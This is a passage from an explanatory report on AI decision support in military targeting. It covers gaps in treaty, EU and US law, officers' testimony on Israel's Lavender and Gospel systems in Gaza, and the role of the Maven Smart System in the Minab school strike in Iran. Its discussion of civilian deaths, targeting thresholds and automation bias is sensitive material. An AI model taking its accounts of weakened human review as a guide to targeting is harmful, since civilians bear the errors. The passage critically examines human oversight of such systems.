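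The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's statement in a United Nations transcript, but the substance was not quite settled. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate praised the chair for bringing the work to "the threshold of consensus". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

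The 2025 draft addressed automation bias only in the context of autonomous weapons, so it would not have protected Christo, the man in the Airwars story. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recounts that early in 2026, some participants complained that the chair's text had lost previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Those are the requirements most likely to make an army investigate how a model behaves.

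The treaty's member states will decide what happens to the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists their Review Conference for 16–20 November 2026. A treaty based on the draft would be valuable for other reasons, but it would apply to Lavender or Maven only if they became part of an autonomous weapon.

A separate UN process covers military AI more broadly. Under a General Assembly resolution, governments and other organisations held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for these meetings, Human Rights Watch urged states to work out common good practice for testing, legal review, auditing and reviews after an attack. Such practices would be useful for decision support, particularly if they included keeping the evidence behind each recommendation, but informal exchanges can't oblige an army to adopt them.

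Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments. They could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, open a new process for it, or take no specific approach. Blanchard and Bruun think the facts could justify any of these and that the choice will depend on what governments are willing to support. But they recommend that states consider a dedicated process, apply lessons from the talks on autonomous weapons, and commission research where those talks leave questions unanswered.

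Adding decision support to the current talks would make use of years of work on human control, but it would reopen a text that took three years to bring close to agreement. Decision support also comes in earlier than autonomous weapons, which act when an army carries out an attack. It can influence a strike from the moment someone starts drawing up a list of targets. A new process could deal with those earlier stages properly, but it would start without an agreed text. Taking no specific approach would be quickest, but it would leave each army to decide how much to examine its software.

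### Civilian rules that exclude armies

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it contains some of the protections that critics want for targeting systems. For example, developers of high-risk civilian systems must help the people supervising those systems stay aware of automation bias.

A police force might buy software that assesses whether a suspect is likely to reoffend, while an army buys a similar model to score people for links to an armed group. The Act's high-risk rules can apply to the police software but not to the army's, even though the army might use the scores to decide whom to kill. If a company sells the same product to both, the Act still covers the civilian version. The army might benefit from some of the resulting safety work, but the Act doesn't guarantee this.

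International scientific reviews leave a similar gap. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that governments commissioned, concentrates on general-purpose AI, so a narrow system such as a military vehicle classifier is outside its focus. The classifier is also outside the mandate of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to cover only non-military matters.

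These limits exist because national security is largely the responsibility of individual EU members, and because a UN panel that had to discuss weapons might never have won enough support to be created. But the limits also affect what gets studied, since experts who work for these bodies have little official reason to ask how a targeting classifier learned to tell civilians from fighters.

### Legal duties in an attack

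The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever software contributed to it. Those planning an attack must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the expected military advantage. These duties still apply when an officer follows a software recommendation.

Human Rights Watch argues that the duties also require an army to understand how its systems are likely to perform. If an army can't anticipate how a classifier will behave in a new district, it can't properly take precautions, even if a particular strike harms no civilians. Human Rights Watch also says an army can't use lack of time as an excuse if it chose software that speeds up its attacks. On this reading, the law already requires a lot of testing but doesn't specify who should do it or how.

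Legal reviews of new weapons are a more direct opportunity for scrutiny. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member countries to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

It is less clear whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make reviews of decision support mandatory on that basis. A legal review can prompt alignment scrutiny but can't replace it. A lawyer reviewing the truck classifier would have good reason to ask for its error rates and the conditions in which engineers tested it, but could find the software lawful for a limited use without learning why it mistakes farm lorries for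 army trucks.

The US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI well beyond autonomous weapons. It calls for states to test their systems and train personnel to reduce automation bias. But endorsing it creates no new legal obligations, and Human Rights Watch criticises this and similar agreements for their abstract language about "responsibility".

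### Proposals in Congress

American law may soon require more assessment. Section 1533 of the defence act for 2026 concerns a Pentagon team that will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money spent, before the framework is ready, on testing systems that contribute to decisions about the use of force. They also propose testing whether decision-support systems still follow operators' intentions under time pressure, which is a form of alignment scrutiny.

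But most of the memo's proposals are for advanced general-purpose models. One is that the Pentagon keep readable records of a system's reasoning, which could help an investigator work out why a language model had recommended a strike. A vehicle classifier doesn't write out its reasoning, so engineers would need to vary its inputs or study its training data to learn why it had given a truck a high score. If the new rules follow the memo closely, they could fill much of the gap for language models but leave a good part of it open for older systems.

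In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI as part of its draft defence bill for 2027. Liang describes several that would help with alignment scrutiny. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and people would have to be able to intervene. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it covered decision support, investigators could look for patterns across many cases of a classifier flagging the wrong vehicle, including those an officer caught.

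The committee gave the job of checking performance to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to consider many of the same issues when it updated its directive. Congress was still debating the defence bill in early December.

Lawmakers have at least heard the argument that autonomous weapons are not the only concern. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI identifies and recommends more targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

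### Whether existing law is enough

There is a serious case for leaving the law as it is. The duty to verify a target is the same whether the information comes from a spy, a photograph or a classifier, and a commander remains responsible in each case. The preamble to the EU's AI Act treats international law as the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Rules written for one technology can also become outdated quickly, as the arguments over the Pentagon's 2023 definitions suggest. Armies also have practical reasons to test their systems, since a model that mistakes civilian lorries for military targets wastes missiles.

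Officers can only check what they can see. Suppose engineers know that the truck classifier does badly in snow, but the screen shows a score of 0.94 and a blurry outline. The officer may do everything a careful person would do in the time available and still approve the wrong target. A court could later decide whether the officer broke the law, but that would be too late to help the driver, and the case might never reveal what was wrong with the model.

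In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether even the Pentagon can get enough data from its suppliers to examine proprietary systems and monitor their performance. They also find that Congress and the public often lack basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they are safe. Secret rules or contract terms may require more testing than public ones, but Congress would struggle to check whether those requirements were adequate or whether anyone had followed them.

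Existing law therefore seems adequate for judging many attacks after they happen, but not for ensuring that someone examines the model beforehand. The Pentagon could start to close that gap by applying the directive's testing rules to targeting software in a command post, so that the truck classifier had to meet the same standard there as on an armed drone. Closing the gap wouldn't necessarily require a new treaty or an entirely new set of tests.

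## Testimony about Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about how Israel's army used AI to choose targets in Gaza comes from officers who spoke anonymously because it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without government approval. They describe three systems that the army used after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings to bomb, Lavender scores how likely people are to be militants, and Where's Daddy? alerts officers when a listed person enters their family home.

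### What the officers described

+972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published the first detailed account of Gospel, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. A former army chief said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day in the May 2021 war. One officer said that staff worked from a checklist and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. Someone looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

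The army has publicised Gospel, so nobody disputes that it exists. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. Engineers trained one algorithm to spot a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer adds the approved targets to a target bank.

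+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) revealed the Lavender system in April 2024, using accounts from six intelligence officers who described its use. Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned from the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those members. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequently changing phones or addresses, could raise a person's score.

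The officers said that, at its peak, Lavender listed 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. The number kept changing because the army moved the cut-off for inclusion. A senior officer identified as B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

For the first two weeks or so, officers used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it was right about 90% of the time. After that, the army approved Lavender's lists wholesale, and officers no longer had to look at the evidence behind a rating. For junior suspects, the only check on identity was whether the person was male. B. spent about 20 seconds on this check for each target, did dozens of them a day, and described having "zero added value as a human".

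Officers then put names from the list into Where's Daddy?, which tracked thousands of people at once. Fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to add. One recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to The Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist." It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the IDF could attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and the expected military advantage and civilian harm must be assessed for each one. It also said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of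 thousands of people in their homes.

Much of the statement describes what the rules require, so it doesn't show what officers did in October 2023. The army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is harder to reconcile with other evidence. According to +972 Magazine, the head of an army data science centre told an audience at Tel Aviv University in 2023 about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranks the results and sets a threshold, and that people make the final decision. Ranking people by likelihood is prediction in the ordinary sense of the word, though the army may distinguish it from identifying them.

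### What later reporting added

Dwoskin spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. They confirmed that Lavender scored people, but their accounts of the checks vary more than those in +972. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained soldiers had sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

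Senior commanders often couldn't tell what they were approving because the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew. An internal audit also found that some Arabic-processing software misinterpreted important slang.

In February 2025, the Associated Press described a translation error involving the Arabic word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade's launch tube, which also means "payment". A machine translated the word wrongly, and the person checking it missed the mistake at first. An intelligence officer who happened to be there caught it, and he said it could have added people who were talking about payments to target lists. In Khlaaf's later retelling, the error did put people on a list, which goes beyond the Associated Press's account. The Associated Press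 doesn't identify the translation model, so the case isn't clear evidence about large language models.

The same officer found that the only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals". It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students. Both stories come from him and concern mistakes he caught, so they show how an error can get past one check, but not how many errors got past every check.

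### The dispute over 20 seconds

Several writers have tried to reconcile the two sides. Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the army was describing how it designed the tools and its procedures, while the officers were describing what happened under pressure. Elliott notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. By its own count, the army dropped 6,000 bombs on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 targets an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were available at any one time to review them.

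If each target needed one lawyer, the lawyer would have about 17 minutes to review it. This is hurried but far longer than 20 seconds, and the army had probably approved some of the targets before the war. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that not every target needs a legal review and that readers should treat unnamed sources with great caution. The pace of bombing makes hasty review plausible, but it doesn't establish how long anyone spent reviewing a name from Lavender.

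Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of automation bias, that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their only source for this is the Washington Post investigation.

That investigation only partly supports them. It reports reviews lasting from three minutes to five hours, which is evidence against treating 20 seconds as normal. But that range covers buildings flagged by Gospel as well as people flagged by Lavender, and the same article reports periods when soldiers checked only that a target was male, or checked nothing. B. was also describing one step for junior suspects, and said that a strike still depended on examining the likely civilian harm. Some officers probably did spend about 20 seconds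 confirming a person's identity during the early weeks, but it seems nobody outside the army knows how common this was.

Kahn and colleagues are probably right that commanders' choices mattered more than any officer's haste, and the testimony in +972 is consistent with this. If commanders decide that 90% accuracy is good enough and tell officers to check only a target's sex, officers who spend a few seconds on a review are following policy. Automation bias may also have played a part, but an officer who follows an order to accept the machine's output isn't necessarily over-trusting it.

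### What the numbers mean

The 90% figure came from a sample of people Lavender had already selected, so it measures precision and doesn't show how many militants Lavender missed. If 90% of the 37,000 people on the list were correctly flagged, about 3,700 were not. Chance alone makes that number uncertain. With a sample of 300, for example, the true precision could easily have been from 87% to 93%, which would mean about 2,600 to 4,800 errors.

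The army also ran this check before it started relying on the lists, and it later lowered the threshold at times. A lower threshold would normally reduce precision, as it did for the truck model. To use invented figures, if a list had 27,000 names at 90% precision and the army added 10,000 lower-scoring people, of whom 70% were militants, the list would contain 5,700 errors instead of the 3,700 expected at 90% precision.

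It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. In one passage, +972 describes the check as measuring a person's affiliation with Hamas, and in another it treats the remaining 10% as people outside the military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. If the check measured affiliation, staff could have marked Lavender as correct for flagging a police officer. +972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, describes the 10% as errors even by the army's "own lax criteria".

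Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the centre that produced targets, which allows a rough estimate of how long more careful reviews would have taken.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Share for each of 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | about 6 hours |
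| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 62 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | about 617 hours |

A team of 300 could have spent half an hour on each name and finished in about eight working days. Not all 300 were reviewers, and those who were also had to check targets from Gospel, but a shortage of staff still doesn't fully explain such short reviews. The officers described constant pressure for more targets, and one argued that junior militants weren't worth the time.

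The figure of 3,700 is an estimate of how many people Lavender wrongly listed, and the 206 hours are an amount of work, so neither is a count of deaths. The army did not attack everyone on the list. One officer said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Some strikes missed their target because he was not at home. Others killed a correctly identified militant along with his family, and those relatives would not be among the 3,700.

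Tracing a particular death to the software is often impossible. In November 2023, an Israeli airstrike on a car in southern Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had probably picked out a house and that the mistake could have happened at any point after that. The army said it had not used AI during the strike itself, but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

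### Four possible faults

The testimony describes at least four things that could have gone wrong: the labels Lavender learned from, the threshold, the human review, and the number of civilians the army was prepared to kill. Fixing one would not fix the others. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia for the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. But officers are better placed to know about some of these faults than about others.

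+972's sources are best placed to describe the limit on civilian deaths, because they had to apply it. They said it was 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant in the early weeks. B. said it later fell to five and then rose again. The Washington Post cites soldiers' testimony, collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, that the limit was about 15. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, said that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The army denies setting such limits by category, and the outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, but this is still the best-supported of the four claims. The limit is a matter of policy, so it would have been the same even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate.

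The software that estimated civilian harm could be wrong too. A soldier told Dwoskin that his unit had estimated how many people were left in an area by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and dividing by the number of residents. If the result was 25% or less, the system showed a green light, and a commander could decide whether to bomb. Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district, and 2,000 phones are still connected. The formula gives 20%, even if 3,000 children without phones are also there, which would mean half the population has stayed. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that the four Israeli tools it documented relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

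B.'s account is good evidence of how B. reviewed targets, but weaker evidence of how other officers did. To find the typical review time, an investigator would need the system's logs. The testimony does show why checking a target's sex was a poor safeguard. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, and listening for a male voice would not catch those mistakes.

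The officers' testimony and the Tel Aviv lecture both support the claim that people set the threshold, and B. says the army lowered it when targets ran short. None of the officers gave the actual scores or said how many more civilians each change added. The army would need to repeat its accuracy check at each threshold to find out.

The training labels matter most for alignment, but the evidence about them is the weakest. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The source did not consider these workers, who were employed by the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, to be militants. If the labels treated them as militants, a model that flagged similar people would have been doing what it was trained to do.

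*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Whether a civil defence worker may be attacked is a question of legal qualification. Mistaking a man for his militant brother because he has the brother's phone is an identification error, which better labels wouldn't prevent.

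There is some evidence that Lavender flagged people its own users did not want as targets. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system also flagged police and civil defence workers, who posed little danger to soldiers and were not worth bombing. That would be a failure of alignment even by the standards of officers who supported the bombing. But B. blames the broader definition, and a lower threshold might have had the same effect as bad labels.

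The army could separate these causes by removing the civil defence workers from the training data, retraining Lavender and comparing the new list with the old one at the same threshold. It could also check who its strikes had killed and use the errors to correct the model. In a RUSI commentary, Sylvia found no sign that the army was correcting its models in this way during the war, and cited +972's report that the army had stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants.

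## The Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces had struck the school by mistake, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer. The US military had been using the Maven Smart System to plan its strikes, and by late September it had still not officially accepted responsibility for this one. It isn't clear that a machine rated anything in Minab, whereas the dispute over Lavender is about how carefully people checked a machine's ratings.

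### From image recognition to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests over its part in AI targeting. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, replaced it. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), dates the first use of Maven's models to December 2017, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia.

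In 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. During the raid, a Maven model detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the model correctly detected a vehicle but gave the commander no information about who was in it.

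Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians. According to the article's headline, harm increased after Maven arrived. But the military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so outsiders can't tell whether Maven contributed to the increase.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the results of image recognition with radar, intercepted messages and intelligence reports. Its map outlines potential targets in yellow and marks friendly forces and no-strike zones, such as schools and hospitals, in blue. Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that planners can put a strike together by clicking and dragging items on a screen. The system can also suggest targets and help staff choose munitions. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a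 commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, notes that the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, giving it long-term status in the department.

Language models were added to Maven later. Albergotti describes Claude scanning and summarising documents and passing the results to Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. By contrast, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) disputes a common account of Claude's role. The narrower description is more credible because two outlets with their own sources give it, but the Pentagon has published no record of which model produced which suggestion.

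This makes the phrase "Maven recommended the target" hard to interpret. It could mean that an image classifier detected something, that a language model flagged a document, or that ordinary software retrieved an entry from a list people drew up years earlier. Only the first two would involve a machine-learning model.

### How fast it is

Palantir architect Chad Wahlquist says Maven has let the Pentagon cut the number of intelligence officers it needs for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an analysis for Newsweek, reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in about a month. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and more than 400 a day over the month.

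Wahlquist works for the supplier, and his figure doesn't show whether the smaller team made more mistakes. If 20 people checked 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 person-minutes for each target, compared with 24 person-hours for a staff of 2,000. These calculations don't describe what happened in Iran, where planners had prepared many targets long before the war and the Pentagon hasn't disclosed how many people checked them.

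The usefulness of a fast system depends on the targets it helps to find. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, the head of US Central Command, which ran the war, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Israeli officers described similar pressure to find more targets in Gaza.

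### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. A wall was built between them between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times, or in about 2017, according to TribLive. Satellite images also show that someone removed a watchtower and painted the school's walls bright pink and blue. Online maps labelled the building as a school, and the school's website had information about pupils and teachers.

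The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the school was one of more than 30 with the same name for children of families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. This doesn't make it a military target, because children are civilians whatever their parents do.

American records still classified the building as part of the base. In a Guardian article, reposted by Reader Supported News as *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official explained that specialised analysts usually designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with several layers of oversight. The building may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the target data.

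In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors flagged long-standing faults in the system in 2020.

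The reviewers reportedly used imagery that was seven years old. If that figure is right, the pictures were taken around 2019, after the wall had gone up, and should have shown a separate compound, so their age can't fully explain the error. Albergotti's sources say the change was subtle and that reviewers who didn't compare recent images with earlier ones had little reason to doubt the label. Catching the error also required someone to look at the pictures and ask what the building was now used for.

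The best-supported step in the sequence is that Central Command officers created the coordinates from the DIA's data before the attack. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that the Associated Press heard the same account from a US official and a second person familiar with the preliminary findings.

Much less is known about the next step, the recommendation. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites media reports that Maven carried over the wrong classification from the database. That would be normal for a platform that displays data from other systems. But nobody has published the logs, so it is unclear whether Maven ranked the school, suggested a weapon for it or only showed it on a map.

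People should then have had at least one more chance to catch the mistake. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would normally look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting.

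A commander approved the strike, as American procedure requires, but the Pentagon hasn't disclosed who the commander was or what evidence they saw. The missile struck at about 10:45 a.m. local time, according to the provincial governor, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school was the northernmost of at least seven buildings hit, and the others were inside the base, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

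The newsletter writer msukhareva notes that an Al Jazeera investigation raised the possibility that the attack was deliberate, but argues that old data is the better explanation. The preliminary inquiry supports that view.

### How many people died

Early figures came mostly from Iranian officials, who told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 of the dead were students, a figure Reuters could not confirm. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and could immediately match some to names and ages on body bags and caskets.

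Later totals are somewhat lower. In July, Opinio Juris reported at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. In November, O'Connor reported 156 dead, 120 of them children. Bloomberg's September investigation put the number of children killed at 123, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Ведомости (2026). *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how Airwars spent months compiling a public record of the names and ages of the dead, which the Associated Press used for its reconstruction. The most credible estimate is now about 155 deaths, including roughly 120 children.

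### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

In a 2019 law, Congress directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration later set up teams to help. The teams advised commanders on whether targets were really military and how many civilians were nearby, suggested smaller weapons, and helped compile no-strike lists of places such as schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by 90%, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026).

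TribLive reports that updates to the no-strike list stopped after the cuts, and that Central Command denies that it had only one person on the task. The denial doesn't contradict the 90% figure, which seems to describe the teams across the whole department. A command that started with 20 specialists and lost 90% of them would still have two. But neither number shows how many people were checking Iranian targets in February.

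The cuts can't explain how the error began, because the wall was there by about 2017 and the wrong entry survived for years, even when the teams were fully staffed. The cuts may help explain why nobody caught the error just before the war, since a team preparing a no-strike list would have had good reason to look up the schools in Minab. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, says in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that nobody verified whether the site was still a military target. That fits the other reports, but as a former adviser he may not know what Central Command's planners did.

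### What the companies and officials say

Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Anthropic may not know, since the Pentagon was using Claude inside another company's platform on classified work. If so, a developer known for testing its models at length can't tell whether one of them contributed to a strike that killed about 120 children.

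Central Command initially declined to comment on whether AI had a role, citing the inquiry. Its spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, said more generally that AI tools help soldiers make "smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg's coverage, Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself.

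Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its makers programmed it to do, while the people using it may have been unable to keep up. Even if that is true, there could still be an alignment problem. If nobody asked the engineers to check the database against other evidence, a platform may correctly display every building the database lists as military when its operators want only those that are military today.

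Larry Lewis, who used to advise the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, similarly says in O'Connor's article that armies rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat this kind of error faster.

The concept of alignment is of limited use here. The part of Maven that retrieved the school's entry may have done little more than look up stored records quickly, and a lookup system isn't misaligned just because one of its records is outdated. A routine audit of the data could have found the error without any study of how a model behaves.

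### Whether the strike would have happened without AI

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, lists the strike as Incident 1492, but the entry's title describes the targeting system as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated. That caution is sensible because there are two very different accounts of what went wrong.

Albergotti blames the thousands of people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photos to build target lists. The base was a fixed site that planners had chosen in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a commentary by dolos, suggests that the building probably entered an old contingency plan for war with Iran while it was still part of the base. That is a guess, but the American military had similar problems before Maven. The Los Angeles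 Times found that some of the military's target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, also holds people responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He said targeting was a neglected career that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. Shanahan has a reason to defend military AI because he helped introduce it, but he is criticizing his own institution.

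Defense One (2026) argues that Maven processed targets faster than people could verify them. Bloomberg's investigation gives this view more weight. According to Ведомости, the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images, and excessive trust in AI. Albergotti's article appeared in March, six months earlier, and relied on former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Its conclusion that early suspicions about AI had "turned out to be wrong" was premature.

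The published summaries don't explain what this excessive trust involved. Officers might have assumed that Maven had already checked whether the site was still military, which would be a clear case of automation bias. Or commanders might have trusted AI to manage a bombing campaign that was too large for their staff to review. Showing officers how old the evidence is would address the first problem, while the second would require fewer strikes or more reviewers. The Los Angeles Times report doesn't settle which happened, and it may not be independent of Bloomberg's work, since the DIA gave its response to Bloomberg.

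American planners would probably have attacked the base even without Maven. President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, and the outdated entry would have been just as wrong on a paper list. But without software to help plan more than 1,000 strikes in a day, the military would probably have attacked fewer places on the first morning, and might have hit the base later. Schools tend to close once bombing starts, so a strike on the same building a few days later might have killed far fewer people. AI could therefore have increased the number of deaths even if it played no part in choosing the target.

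### Whether a better model would have prevented it

Maven's recognition models do worse than human analysts, according to Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times, but nothing published so far suggests that a model misread an image of the school. A more accurate vehicle classifier would not have helped if it was never run on images of the building, or if its results couldn't override the database.

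Other models might have caught the mistake. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images to find changes such as a new wall or entrance. The American military already had this technology, but Albergotti's sources say reviewers normally requested a comparison only after noticing something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested one in Minab. If nobody did, the fault was in the procedure, because it relied on a reviewer becoming suspicious first.

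A language model with internet access could also have searched for the site's name or location. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The model would then have needed a way to report that the public evidence contradicted the military database, and someone would have needed to read the report before the missile launch.

A hypothetical example shows roughly how much work checking would take. Suppose five of 1,000 planned targets are civilian sites with outdated entries, and the checking software catches four of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 995, it will produce about 54 warnings, most of them false alarms. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 27 hours, or less than an hour and a half for each member of a team of 20. That is little work compared with the lives it might save, but the software would still miss one of the five civilian sites.

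Better technology could plausibly have prevented the strike, but only if the military had connected it to the right information and given people time to act on its warnings. A person with a web browser could have done the same check. AI's advantage is that it can repeat the check for thousands of targets without fatigue, which matters more when AI has already multiplied the number of targets.

### The unpublished inquiry

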